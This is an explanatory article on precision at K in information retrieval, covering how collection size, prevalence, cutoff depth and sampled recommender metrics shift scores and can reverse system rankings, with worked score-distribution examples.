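# Precision at K and the size of the evaluation set: why model rankings change and when ranking metrics can be trusted

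## Precision at K and the different sizes of an evaluation set

Precision at K, written P@K, is the share of relevant items among the first K items that a ranking system returns for a query. It is a standard measure in information retrieval, and builders of recommender systems use it too. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* notes that web searchers care mostly about how many good results appear on the first page or the first few pages. P@10 roughly measures this.

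Researchers often cannot test a system on everything it will eventually have to rank, so they test it on a part and expect the system that does best there to do best on the whole. *The “generality” effect and the retrieval evaluation for large collections* (Salton, 1972) already described evaluators who tested on small subsections of a document file and extrapolated the results to larger sizes. This is safe for choosing between two systems only if their order stays the same when the size of the evaluation changes. Under P@K the order sometimes changes, and "size" can mean several different things.

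### One list, six metrics

A query is whatever prompts a ranking, such as words typed into a search box or a user for whom a shop picks products. The collection is the set of n items that the system ranks for that query. Most systems give every item a score and sort by score. An item is relevant if it meets the need behind the query. Relevance here is either yes or no, and R is the number of relevant items in the collection.

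For example, a system might rank ten items, four of them relevant, and put the relevant ones at ranks 2, 3, 5 and 9. With 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant, the ranking from top to bottom is 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 0.

Precision at K (P@K) is the number of relevant items in the first K, divided by K. In the ten-item example, P@1 is 0, P@3 is 2/3, P@5 is 3/5 and P@10 is 4/10. The order within the first K doesn't affect P@K, so if the relevant item at rank 5 moved up to rank 1, P@5 would still be 0.6. P@10 would be 0.4 for any ordering, because the first 10 items are the whole collection. That value, R/n, is the prevalence of relevant items and also the average P@K of a random shuffle at every cutoff.

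An evaluation normally averages P@K over many queries. If a system gets a P@5 of 0.6 on one query and 0.2 on another, its average P@5 over the two is 0.4.

Five other metrics recur in the literature, and the same list serves for all of them.

**Recall at K = (relevant items in the first K) / R.** It is the share of all relevant items that the system found by rank K. Recall at 5 is 3/4.

Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant item, which here gives 1/2. In *Metrics, Statistics, Tests*, Sakai recommends it for searches in which the user needs only one item, such as a particular home page.

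Average precision (AP) is the sum of P@r over every rank r that holds a relevant item, divided by R, the total number of relevant items. If there are four relevant items, at ranks 2, 3, 5 and 9, AP is (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/5 + 4/9) / 4, or 0.553. A relevant item that the system never returns adds zero to the sum.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives each relevant item a credit of 1/log₂(r + 1), where r is the item's rank, so items further down the list count for less. NDCG is the sum of these credits divided by the sum for a perfect ordering. The credits here add up to 1.819 and a perfect ordering would give 2.562, so NDCG is 0.710. Several variants exist, and many of them also allow for grades of relevance.

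**AUC = (relevant–irrelevant pairs in the right order) / (R × (n − R)).** This is the probability that a random relevant item ranks above a random irrelevant one. Four relevant and six irrelevant items make 24 pairs. The system orders 15 of them correctly, so its AUC is 0.625. A random shuffle gets 0.5 on average.

Authors often cut off AP and NDCG at rank K too, and their values then depend on the exact definition. *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling* (Rendle, 2019) divides the truncated AP by the smaller of R and K. For the ten-item list, this gives an AP of 0.25 at cutoff 2, while dividing by R gives 0.125.

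The metrics differ most in how much weight they put on the top of the list. This is easiest to see with a single relevant item at rank r among n items, a case Rendle works out. P@K is then 1/K if r is at most K and zero otherwise, AP is 1/r, NDCG is 1/log₂(r + 1), and AUC is (n − r)/(n − 1). Moving the item from rank 2 to rank 1 doubles AP and multiplies NDCG by 1.58, but it raises AUC by the same amount as moving the item from rank 101 to rank 100.

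Only the AUC formula among these contains n, but the size of the collection also affects P@K. The collection determines which items can appear in the first K places, and therefore affects the count in the numerator.

### Five quantities called size

A "large" evaluation may have many items in the collection (n), many relevant items per query (R), many queries, many judged results, or a deep cutoff (K), and it can be large in one of these respects but small in another. In *On Document Populations and Measures of IR Effectiveness*, Robertson (2007) describes a typical document-search test as having perhaps 50 queries, at least many hundreds of thousands of documents, and tens or hundreds of relevant documents per query, sometimes fewer than ten. He argues that the small number of relevant documents deserves more attention than it gets, because a score based on two relevant documents is a much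 rougher measurement than one based on twenty. The usual average over queries gives both scores the same weight.

Two ratios relate these quantities. The first is prevalence, R/n, introduced earlier, which older papers call generality and write as G. The second is relative depth, K/n, the cutoff as a share of the collection. Changing n while holding K fixed changes the relative depth. In Robertson's example of a million documents, P@10 is precision at a relative depth of 0.00001. If the collection is cut to 100,000 documents, the metric is still called P@10, but its relative depth is ten times greater, at 0.0001.

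In large collections, nobody knows R exactly, because people would have to read millions of items to judge their relevance. The usual solution is pooling, in which assessors judge the top results of a number of systems and treat everything else as irrelevant. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, point out that a pool of constant size covers a smaller share of the collection as the collection grows.

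If assessors had judged only the first five items of the ten-item list, the relevant item at rank 9 would count as irrelevant. P@5 would stay at 0.6, P@10 would fall from 0.4 to 0.3, and recall at 5 would rise from 0.75 to 1, all with no change in the system. P@K is fairly robust to incomplete judging, since it needs judgements only down to rank K and no estimate of R. For a collection of 20 million documents at TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference (a long-running series of shared search evaluations), the organisers judged only the first 20 results of each participating system and computed P@20. Cormack, Lhotak and Palmer (1999), in *Estimating Precision by Random Sampling*, considered this adequate for comparing the participants with one another. A new system would retrieve unjudged documents and need fresh assessments.

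### Two ways to change the number of items

Even if we consider only n, "a smaller collection" is ambiguous. Uniform subsampling draws items at random regardless of relevance, so on average it leaves prevalence unchanged. Adding distractors lowers prevalence, because it adds irrelevant items while the relevant ones stay the same. What the recommender literature calls a sampled metric does the reverse. The evaluator keeps all the relevant items and ranks them with only a random sample of the irrelevant ones, which raises prevalence, often by a great deal.

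The table starts from a collection of 10,000 items, 50 of them relevant. The last column gives the highest P@20 any system could reach.

| Collection | Items | Relevant items | Prevalence | Highest possible P@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Uniform subsample of one tenth | 1,000 | 5 (on average) | 0.5% | 0.25 (with 5 relevant) |
| All relevant items and 950 random irrelevant ones | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 1 |
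| Original and 90,000 distractors | 100,000 | 50 | 0.05% | 1 |

The two collections of 1,000 items differ tenfold in prevalence, and a P@20 from one is not comparable with a P@20 from the other.

Whether P@K rises or falls also depends on how the collection grows. If a system scores each item independently, an added distractor can only push relevant items down or leave them where they are, so P@K falls or stays the same. On the ten-item list, a distractor that lands at rank 4 moves the relevant item at rank 5 to rank 6 and cuts P@5 from 0.6 to 0.4. A collection that grows uniformly also gains new relevant items, some of them with high scores, so P@K usually rises. Reports that precision falls in larger collections and reports that it rises can therefore both be correct.

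Uniform growth is impossible for some queries. Robertson treats searches for one known document or one home page separately, which have only one relevant item however large the collection becomes. Every item added is a distractor for such a query.

### The ceiling on precision at K

If there are R relevant items, a system cannot put more than R of them into its first K places, so when R is smaller than K, P@K cannot exceed R/K. The last column of the table follows from this limit. With two relevant items, even a perfect system has a P@20 of at most 2/20, or 0.1, and with eight, the example Stanford NLP uses, the maximum is 0.4.

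A low ceiling also makes systems harder to tell apart. With two relevant items, P@20 can only be 0, 0.05 or 0.1, so many pairs of systems will tie. Uniform subsampling lowers R, which lowers the ceiling on any query where R drops below K. Part of a fall in P@K on a small subsample may therefore come from this limit rather than from worse rankings.

The ceiling affects averages too. On one query, P@K and recall at K always order two systems the same way, since they divide the same count by different constants, but their averages over several queries can disagree. Suppose one query has 2 relevant items and another has 20, with K = 10. System A finds both items on the small query and 5 on the large one, while system B finds 1 and 8. B has the higher average P@10 (0.45 against 0.35), but A has the higher average recall (0.625 against 0.45). The query with 20 relevant items dominates the precision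 average because a system can't score above 0.2 on the other query. Stanford NLP gives this reason for saying that P@K averages poorly. One remedy is R-precision, which sets K for each query to R, the number of relevant items, so that a perfect system always scores 1. On the ten-item list, R-precision equals P@4, or 0.5.

### When two evaluations disagree

An experiment on evaluation set size usually produces two rankings of the same systems, one from each evaluation. Kendall's tau is the usual measure of how well they agree. It is the number of pairs of systems that both evaluations order alike, minus the number that they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed rankings.

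Suppose four systems have average P@10 scores of 0.50 (A), 0.45 (B), 0.40 (C) and 0.30 (D) on a full collection, and 0.30, 0.32, 0.25 and 0.20 on a small one. Of the six pairs of systems, five keep their order and only A and B swap, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. All four scores are much lower on the small collection, but this doesn't affect tau, which depends only on order.

If C and D had swapped instead of A and B, tau would again be 0.67, even though both evaluations would have had the same winner. Sakai lists among tau's weaknesses that it gives swaps the same weight at every position, and describes a variant that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. When there are no ties, a tau of 0.9 means that 5% of the pairs changed order, and a tau of 0.8 means that 10% did.

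A reversal is a pair of systems that two evaluations order differently, and its cause can't be determined from tau. Some reversals happen by chance. Suppose system X has a true average P@10 of 0.40, system Y has one of 0.38, and the gap between them varies from query to query with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 25 queries, the average gap has a standard error of 0.04, twice the true difference, so Y will come out ahead about 31% of the time if the average gap is roughly normal. With 2,500 queries, the standard error is 0.004, and Y will practically never come out ahead. *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error* (Voorhees and Buckley, 2002) bases its error rate on this kind of reversal, defining it as the likelihood that another set of queries of the same size would lead to a different conclusion.

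Other reversals are systematic, meaning that they are present in the expected scores. Suppose that on a smaller collection X's true average is 0.28 and Y's is 0.30. Adding queries on that collection will make the evaluator more certain that Y is better, which is correct for the small collection but wrong for the large one. Rendle formalizes this idea for sampled metrics, calling a metric consistent under sampling if its expected sampled value ranks any two systems in the same order as the full metric. Where consistency fails for a pair of systems, the reversal is systematic, and repeated sampling will not correct it.

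Adding queries will correct a chance reversal, but a systematic one calls for a different collection, cutoff or metric. A common reliability check, which Sakai describes as the swap method, catches only chance reversals. The evaluator splits the queries into two halves, ranks the systems on each half, and looks at how often the halves agree. Both halves use the same collection and the same K, so if two systems are in the wrong order because the collection is too small, the error will tend to appear in both halves, and the halves will agree.

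## Theory: why precision at K changes with the size of the collection

In 1997, seven research groups searched both a 20-gigabyte collection and a one-tenth sample of it, and every group had a higher P@20 on the full collection (Hawking, Thistlewaite and Harman, *Scaling Up the TREC Collection*, 1999). Early researchers had expected precision to fall as a collection grows. In their 1983 textbook, Salton and McGill reasoned that the number of relevant documents retrieved was unlikely to increase in proportion to the collection.

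Hawking and colleagues suggest that Salton and McGill may have assumed that prevalence, the proportion of documents that are relevant, falls as a collection grows. A representative sample should have about the same prevalence as the full collection, so prevalence gave no reason to expect lower precision in the full collection. Equal prevalence does not obviously explain a rise in precision either. A collection ten times as large has ten times as many relevant documents, but it should also have ten times as many high-scoring irrelevant ones, which would leave precision unchanged.

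### Five hypotheses

The paper lists five explanations from participants. One, the ceiling hypothesis, is that many queries had too few relevant documents in the sample to fill 20 places. Another, the replication hypothesis, treats the full collection as ten copies of the sample. The top 20 results from the full collection would then be ten copies of each of the sample's top two documents, so P@20 on the full collection would equal P@2 on the sample.

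The recall hypothesis is based on the precision-recall curve, which should be the same for a collection and a representative sample of it. If the top 20 results from the sample contain a tenth of its relevant documents, the top 20 from the full collection contain a much smaller share of the relevant documents there. P@20 on the full collection is therefore measured at lower recall, where precision is usually higher.

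According to the score hypothesis, relevant and irrelevant documents each have their own score distribution, which is the same in both collections. The full collection has many more documents above any given score, so the cutoff score for its top 20 is higher. Relevant documents make up a larger share of the documents above this higher cutoff.

The term-count hypothesis is that small samples may produce worse rankings because they give unreliable estimates of how rare each query word is. Most of the systems gave more weight to rare query words, and measured rarity by counting the documents in the collection that contained each word. The University of Waterloo's system did not use such counts, but its precision also rose with collection size.

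The replication, recall and score hypotheses express the same idea. The first 20 results reach less deep into a larger collection, and results near the top are more often relevant, so precision at 20 is higher. The replication hypothesis measures depth as a share of the collection, the recall hypothesis as a share of the relevant documents, and the score hypothesis by the score of the 20th result.

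### The score-distribution model

A 1963 paper by Swets introduced score distributions to information retrieval. Robertson uses them to ask what each metric would measure if the collection grew without limit. His model treats each query separately and assumes that an item's score depends only on the query and the item, and that the collection is a random sample from a much larger population. Under these assumptions, the prevalence G and the two score distributions are, on average, the same for a collection of any size.

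Choose a score t as a threshold. Let F_R(t) be the share of relevant items that score above t, which is the recall at that threshold. Let F_N(t) be the share of irrelevant items that score above t, a quantity known as fallout. Of n items, G·n are relevant, and on average G·n·F_R(t) of these score above t. So do (1 − G)·n·F_N(t) irrelevant items. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and n cancels:

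**Precision above t = G·F_R(t) / (G·F_R(t) + (1 − G)·F_N(t))**

So the argument for constant precision is correct if the threshold stays where it is. P@K fixes the number of results instead, and t has to be the score that leaves K items above it:

**n × (G·F_R(t) + (1 − G)·F_N(t)) = K**

If n grows while K stays the same, the expression in brackets must shrink, which requires a higher t. P@K on a larger collection is therefore precision above a higher score threshold.

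Dividing both sides by n shows that the threshold depends on K and n only through their ratio, the relative depth K/n. A system's precision curve gives its precision at each relative depth. Enlarging the collection moves P@K along this curve toward the top of the ranking. Robertson concludes that P@K does not estimate any property of the underlying population, because its value keeps changing as the sample grows. Precision at a fixed relative depth does estimate such a property.

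As an example, suppose that 1% of items are relevant. Irrelevant scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and relevant scores follow one with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The two equations then give these values for K = 10:

| Items (n) | Relevant items, on average | Threshold t | Recall | P@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 363 | 3.6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 3,421 | 34 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
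| 38,600 | 386 | 4 | 0.023 | 0.88 |
| 726,000 | 7,260 | 5 | 0.0013 | 0.98 |

The system is equally good at telling relevant from irrelevant items in all four rows. Its AUC is about 0.92 throughout.

P@10 rises when the collection grows from 3,421 to 38,600 items because an item needs a higher score to reach the top 10. In the larger collection, about 113 items score above 3, of which 61 are relevant and 52 are not, so precision above that score is still 0.54. But P@10 counts only the best 10 of the 113, which score above about 4. Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 keeps about one in 7 of the relevant items and only one in 43 of the irrelevant ones.

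The same step shows that the ceiling hypothesis explains only part of the rise. With 3.6 relevant items, P@10 cannot exceed 0.36, so the ceiling does limit the score in the first row. With 34 relevant items, a perfect system would already score 1, yet P@10 still rises from 0.54 to 0.88.

### Matching cutoffs across collection sizes

If precision depends on relative depth, then a P@K measured on a small collection should equal precision at some larger cutoff on a big one. Cormack and colleagues worked out which cutoff. For random samples of n₁ and n₂ documents from the same population, precision at K₁ in the first should match precision at K₂ in the second when

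**(K₁ + 1) / n₁ = (K₂ + 1) / n₂**

The derivation defines a document's depth as the probability that a random document scores at least as high, which does not depend on collection size. In a sample of n documents, the top one has an expected depth of about 1/n, the second 2/n, and the Kth K/n. Each document therefore gives information about the precision curve near its depth. The average of the depths from 1/n to K/n is (K + 1)/(2n), the midpoint of the range from 0 to (K + 1)/n, so P@K estimates precision over that range. Setting the ranges equal for two collections gives the rule.

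The added 1 matters most at small cutoffs. Under the replication hypothesis, P@20 on a full collection equals P@2 on a one-tenth sample. Under the rule of Cormack and colleagues, the matching cutoff is 1.1, estimated by interpolating between P@1 and P@2. The rule is the better guide because a larger collection adds new documents between the old ones, not copies of them. The sample's top two documents would rank at about 10 and 20 in the full collection. Their average rank is 15, while the average rank of the full collection's top 20 is 10.5. P@2 on the sample therefore measures precision too far down the full ranking.

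The rule also holds for averages over queries. The relative depth is the same for every query, so if precision matches on each query, the averages match too, even when prevalence differs widely between queries.

Cormack and colleagues tested the rule on a TREC collection of about 540,000 documents. They drew 200 random subsets at each of eight sizes, from the full collection down to 1/128 of it (about 4,200 documents). They plotted P@K against (K + 1) divided by the subset size for three sets of search results, including the best automatic and the best manual one submitted that year. If the rule holds, the curves for all eight sizes should coincide.

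The estimates nearly matched the measured values, except for a small upward bias at the lowest values, where the estimate uses only P@1. A precision curve that drops steeply and then flattens would produce this bias, because the midpoint argument is exact only for a straight line. The estimates also varied more between subsets when the subsets were small or K was low. The test is narrow, with three sets of results on one collection, but it covers a wide range of sizes and the rule has no fitted constants.

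The rule was meant to reduce the judging needed to evaluate a system on a huge collection. Assessors would judge nearly every document in a random subset of the collection. The system would search the whole collection, and the evaluator would remove all unjudged documents from the results before computing precision. The rule would then convert that precision into a P@K for the full collection.

This conversion has a lower limit, because no cutoff on the subset can be smaller than 1. Putting K₁ = 1 into the rule gives the smallest cutoff that a sample can predict:

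**K₂ = 2n₂/n₁ − 1**

A sample of one-tenth of the collection can predict P@19 on the full collection, but not P@10. Predicting P@10 takes a sample of at least 2/11 of the collection, or about 18%, while 2% is enough for P@100. Cormack and colleagues considered 125,000 documents a reasonable sample for collections of TREC's size and larger. A sample of that size could predict P@8 on a collection of 540,000 documents, but on 20 million documents the smallest cutoff it could predict is 319. For smaller cutoffs, they suggest extrapolating from larger ones or having assessors judge the top results directly.

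### When precision stops rising or falls

Extrapolation depends on the shape of the precision curve near the very top of the ranking, where precision may not keep rising. Madigan, Vardi and Weissman (2003) analysed the problem mathematically in *On Retrieval Properties of Samples of Large Collections* and found that P@K typically increases with collection size, but approaches a constant for some score distributions.

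The precision formula shows why, once rewritten as odds:

**Precision / (1 − precision) = G / (1 − G) × F_R(t) / F_N(t)**

Prevalence is fixed under uniform growth, so the change in P@K depends on whether F_R(t)/F_N(t) rises with t. This ratio is the average of the density ratio f_R/f_N over the irrelevant items that score above t. The density ratio at a given score measures how much more common that score is among relevant items than among irrelevant ones. If it rises with the score, its average above t rises with t, and P@K rises as the collection grows.

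Robertson (2007), in *On score distributions and relevance*, argues that in any good system, higher-scoring items should be relevant at least as often as lower-scoring ones. If items in some band of scores were relevant less often than the items just below them, the developer could improve the ranking by shuffling the two groups together, and improve it further by swapping them. Since this flaw is easy to fix, one would not expect a good system to have it.

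A rising density ratio may still level off. If it approaches a limit L at the highest scores, F_R/F_N approaches L too, and P@K approaches G·L / (G·L + 1 − G). Precision therefore tends to 1 if the density ratio grows without bound, to a constant below 1 if it levels off, and to 0 if it falls to zero. The table gives one or two examples of each case, assuming that 1% of items are relevant where the limit depends on prevalence.

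| Irrelevant scores | Relevant scores | Density ratio at the top | Limit of P@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, s.d. 1 | Normal, mean 2, s.d. 1 | Grows without bound | 1 |
| Exponential | Exponential with a larger mean | Grows without bound | 1 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | The same, shifted up by 3 | Stays at 20.1 | 0.17 |
| Normal, mean 0, s.d. 1, but one item in 200 scores like a relevant one | Normal, mean 2, s.d. 1 | Levels off at 200 | 0.67 |
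| Normal, mean 0, s.d. 1 | Normal, mean 2, s.d. 0.5 | Falls to zero | 0 |
| Exponential | Normal | Falls to zero | 0 |

With the shifted exponential scores, P@10 is about 0.17 for every collection of more than about 170 items, because raising the threshold removes relevant and irrelevant items at the same rate.

The row with one deceptive item in 200 shows perhaps the most realistic way for P@10 to reach a constant. Such items might use the right words in the wrong sense, and the system cannot distinguish them from relevant ones. As the threshold rises, ordinary irrelevant items drop out and the deceptive ones stay. On 363 items, P@10 is 0.18 with or without the deceptive items, but on 38,600 items it is 0.62 with them and 0.88 without. An evaluator who had only the small collection could not tell whether to expect 0.62 or 0.88 on the large one.

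Madigan and colleagues also define contamination at K, the number of irrelevant items ranked above the Kth relevant one. If the relevant items are at ranks 2, 3, 5 and 9, contamination at 3 is 2, because the items at ranks 1 and 4 are irrelevant. Where precision tends to a constant P, expected contamination tends to K(1 − P)/P. For K = 10, this limit is about 5 in the case with deceptive items and about 49 in the case of the shifted exponentials.

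Precision falls to zero when the highest scores belong mostly to irrelevant items. In the row where relevant scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, P@10 starts at 0.18 on 363 items, as in the first example, and peaks at about 0.21 near 1,000 items. It falls to 0.01 by about 316,000 items, which is no better than a random shuffle. A search engine could behave like this if it gave its highest scores to spam pages stuffed with query words. Such a system violates Robertson's condition, but the problem might not show up in a small collection that happened to have no such pages.

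The last row of the table is a problem for the theory because it uses what Robertson describes as the most popular model at the time, with exponential scores for irrelevant documents and normal scores for relevant ones. Researchers chose this pair because it fitted observed scores well. Robertson treats its behaviour at the highest scores as a flaw in the model rather than a discovery about search systems. With the values from his own simulations, the formula gives a peak P@10 of about 0.43 at roughly 27 million documents, followed by a decline. His simulated collection had about 12.8 million documents, so P@10 was still rising. Two models can fit the bulk of the scores about equally well and still give opposite predictions for very large collections.

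### Adding only distractors

Salton and McGill's expectation holds when a collection grows only by irrelevant items. If the system scores each item independently, the added items can push relevant items down the ranking but not up, so they cannot raise P@K, whatever the score distributions are.

In the normal example, the two kinds of growth have opposite effects. The initial collection has 3,421 items, 34 of them relevant, and a P@10 of 0.54. Growing it uniformly to 38,600 items raises P@10 to 0.88, while reaching the same size by adding only distractors lowers P@10 to about 0.21. The threshold rises in both cases, but adding only distractors provides no new relevant items that could score above it.

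*When More Documents Hurt RAG* (2026) measured the effect on a real retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, in which a language model answers questions from passages that a search system finds. It used 32 queries whose answers lay in 16 known documents. The experimenters kept those documents in the index and added others at random, with five draws at each intermediate size. The search model and the cutoff of 10 passages stayed the same.

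| Documents in the index | P@10 | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.831 | 1.000 |
| 54 | 0.759 | 0.975 |
| 100 | 0.672 | 0.938 |
| 1,128 | 0.281 | 0.750 |

Precision fell much further than recall. A query can keep its recall as long as one passage from the right document stays in the top 10, while precision drops each time a distractor replaces a relevant passage. The fall in precision may be somewhat overstated, because only passages from the query's own labelled documents counted as relevant, so any useful passage in an added document counted as an error.

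The system in that experiment used dense retrieval, which represents queries and passages as lists of numbers and scores each passage by its similarity to the query. *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes* (2020) proves that the probability of a false positive in such systems depends on the size of the index and the length of those lists. Shorter lists give more false positives. In the paper's experiments, error rates were far above the minimum the proof guarantees, and the systems could even retrieve strings of random letters.

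The rule that distractors cannot raise P@K fails if adding a document changes the scores of the others. For example, a scoring method might weight each query word by 1 divided by the number of documents containing it. Suppose the query is "jaguar speed", and 10 documents contain "jaguar" while 8 contain "speed". A relevant document that mentions only "jaguar" scores 0.1 and ranks below an irrelevant one that mentions only "speed", which scores 0.125. Adding 40 distractors that mention only "speed" lowers that word's weight to 1/48, or about 0.02. The relevant document then ranks above the irrelevant one, which can raise P@K.

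Lionis, MacAvaney and Ganguly (2026), in *Robustness of IR Models to Collection Growth*, compared systems of both kinds. They merged 171,000 research papers from a COVID-19 test collection with 8.8 million web passages from before the pandemic, so each part supplied distractors for the other's queries. On the COVID-19 queries, P@100 fell for every system. It fell by only 3% for SPLADE and 4% for RetroMAE, which score documents independently, but by 21% for CDE and 36% for BM25, which use information about the rest of the collection. For BM25, a standard word-matching formula that uses document counts, P@100 fell from 0.531 to 0.341.

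On the web queries, for which the COVID-19 papers were the distractors, BM25's NDCG over the first ten results rose from 0.479 to 0.480. Independent scoring rules out any such gain, though this one is too small to matter in practice. The size of the losses is harder to interpret because the neural systems had trained on the web passages and the COVID-19 papers made up only 1.9% of the merged collection. Lionis and colleagues acknowledge that these two facts may explain the results as much as the way the systems compute scores does.

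## Theory: when a change of size reverses the order of two systems

The best system on a small collection may not be the best on a large one, because P@K can rise by different amounts for different systems as a collection grows. The amounts differ because the systems' precision curves have different shapes. One system may be almost always right at the very top of its ranking and much worse a little further down, while another makes more mistakes at the top but finds most of the relevant items soon afterwards.

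With K fixed, changing the size from n₁ to n₂ moves each system's P@K along its own precision curve, from relative depth K/n₁ to K/n₂. The system whose curve is higher at a given depth has the higher expected P@K there. **The expected order reverses when the change of size moves the depth past a point where the two curves cross.** If one curve is higher at every depth from K/n₁ to K/n₂, the order is the same at both sizes and at every size in between. This assumes uniform growth and independent scoring, as in Robertson's model, so that each system keeps the same precision curve at every size.

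### A reversal between 3,000 and 14,100 items

System A is the one from the earlier normal example, with 1% of items relevant, K = 10, and relevant scores with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. System B's irrelevant scores have the same distribution as A's, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but its relevant scores have mean 2.5 and standard deviation 0.6. B is better at scoring relevant items above the bulk of the irrelevant ones, with 80% of its relevant items above 2, compared with 50% of A's. But A gives more relevant items exceptionally high scores, with 2.3% above 4, compared with 0.6% for B.

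| Items (n) | P@10 of A | P@10 of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 6,140 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 14,100 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 100,000 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

An evaluator with 3,000 items would choose B, and one with 14,100 items would choose A. The reversal is systematic, so adding queries would not remove it.

The figures only approximate expected P@10, because they give precision above the score that ten items exceed on average, whereas P@10 always counts exactly ten. Replacing the depth K/n with (K + 1)/n, from the rule of Cormack and colleagues, lowers each figure by at most 0.02 and moves the tie from about 6,140 items to about 6,760. Results for single queries would vary much more, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.15, so only an average over many queries would reliably show either system's lead.

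The crossing point can be worked out exactly. Both systems score irrelevant items alike, so where the curves cross they must have the same threshold t and also the same recall. The threshold must then lie equally many standard deviations above the mean relevant score in both systems:

**t − 2 = (t − 2.5) / 0.6, which gives t = 3.25**

Each system gives a score above 3.25 to 10.6% of the relevant items and 0.058% of the irrelevant ones. If 1% of the collection is relevant, these items make up 0.163% of it, which is 10 items in a collection of about 6,140.

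The collection size at which P@K reaches the crossing depends on K and prevalence, although the two retrieval rates at the crossing do not depend on K, n or prevalence. A and B tie on P@20 at about 12,300 items. If only 0.1% of items were relevant, they would tie on P@10 at about 14,700. Changing K on a fixed collection has the same effect as changing n. On 14,100 items, A leads on P@10, but B leads on P@50, with about 0.60 to A's 0.51.

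Adding only irrelevant items (distractors) can also reverse the order. If the collection starts with 3,000 items, 30 of them relevant, B leads until the collection reaches about 11,900 items, where the systems tie at a P@10 of 0.32. With 30,000 irrelevant items, A leads by 0.21 to 0.17. A overtakes B both here and under uniform growth because both kinds of growth raise the threshold, although uniform growth raised both systems' scores and distractors lower them.

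### How far away the crossing is

In this normal model, the curves of two systems whose relevant scores have different standard deviations always cross, though perhaps at a size nobody will reach. If B's standard deviation were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the curves would cross at a score of 7 and P@10 would tie at about 3.5 billion items, so B would be the better choice for any ordinary collection. With equal standard deviations the curves never cross, and the system with the higher mean leads at every size.

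A overtakes B because its P@10 rises faster as the set grows. B's P@10 also rises until about 30,000 items, long after the crossing, and then falls because the scores of its relevant items are less spread out than those of its irrelevant items.

An evaluator can sometimes predict a crossing from a small collection, because lower cutoffs there reach the same relative depths as P@10 on a larger one. On 3,000 items, B leads at P@10 but A leads at P@1, by roughly 0.8 to 0.7. Such a disagreement suggests that P@10 may reverse on a larger collection. This evidence is noisy because P@1 uses only one item per query, and it cannot reveal crossings at relative depths smaller than P@1 reaches.

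When precision is averaged over queries, the two systems' average curves can cross even if their curves for each individual query do not. Suppose that on half of the queries, A leads B by 0.50 to 0.40 in a small collection and by 0.80 to 0.50 in a large one. On the other half, B leads A by 0.50 to 0.30 in the small collection and by 0.60 to 0.40 in the large one. B then has the higher average on the small collection (0.45 to 0.40) and A has the higher average on the large one (0.60 to 0.55), although the better system on each query stays the same.

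### Sampling only the irrelevant items

Sampled metrics for recommender systems remove only irrelevant items, so they change the prevalence of relevant items as well as the size of the evaluation set. Rendle derives the effect for queries with one relevant item.

Suppose the relevant item has rank r among n items. Of the other n − 1 items, r − 1 rank above it, so a randomly drawn irrelevant item ranks above it with probability

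**q = (r − 1) / (n − 1)**

If the evaluator draws m irrelevant items with replacement, the number that rank above the relevant one follows a binomial distribution. The relevant item's rank in the sampled list is therefore

**sampled rank = 1 + Binomial(m, q)**

Let M(i) be the value of a metric when the relevant item is at rank i. Its expected sampled value is the average of M over the possible sampled ranks, weighted by their probabilities:

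**E[M] = Σ C(m, x) · qˣ · (1 − q)ᵐ⁻ˣ · M(x + 1), summed over x from 0 to m**

For recall at K, M is 1 at the first K ranks and 0 below them, so the sum is the probability that at most K − 1 of the sampled items rank above the relevant one. P@K is this probability divided by K, so it orders systems the same way. For average precision, the sum simplifies to (1 − (1 − q)ᵐ⁺¹) / ((m + 1)q) when r is greater than 1.

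Among these metrics, only AUC has an expected value that doesn't depend on m. The expected share of sampled items ranked below the relevant one is 1 − q, or (n − r)/(n − 1), which is the exact AUC.

*On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System* (Li, 2023) also gives the formula for draws without replacement. A hypergeometric distribution replaces the binomial one, and if the evaluator draws every irrelevant item, the sampled rank equals the true rank.

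Suppose a catalogue has 10,001 items, and the evaluation uses 100 sampled items and a cutoff of 10. Recommender A ranks the relevant item 5th in 20% of queries and 5,001st in the rest. Recommender B always ranks it 501st. Exact recall at 10 is 0.20 for A and 0 for B.

B looks far better in the sampled lists, where its expected recall at 10 is 0.97, compared with 0.20 for A. Each of B's items at rank 501 has a q of 0.05, so on average 5 of the 100 sampled items rank above it, and it makes the top 10 with probability 0.97. A's items at rank 5 almost always make the top 10, but its items at rank 5,001 have about 50 sampled items above them and almost never do.

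| True rank | Exact recall at 10 | Expected recall at 10 with 100 sampled items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 501 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 1,001 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 1,501 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 5,001 | 0 | 0.00 |

The sampled metric barely distinguishes rank 5 from rank 501. It measures something closer to whether the relevant item is in the top 1,000. Li, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *On Sampling Top-K Recommendation Evaluation*, make this correspondence more precise. They show that sampled recall at K approximates exact recall at a deeper cutoff, one version of which is

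**f(K) = (K − ½)(n − 1)/m + ½, rounded down**

In the example, f(10) is 950. Exact recall at 950 is 0.20 for A and 1 for B, close to the sampled values. The sampled comparison is therefore roughly correct for a cutoff of 950, but it is a mistake to read it as a comparison at 10. The formula is an approximation because the true credit falls gradually with rank instead of dropping sharply at 950. The best-fitting cutoff also depends on how a system's ranks are distributed, so it can differ between two systems.

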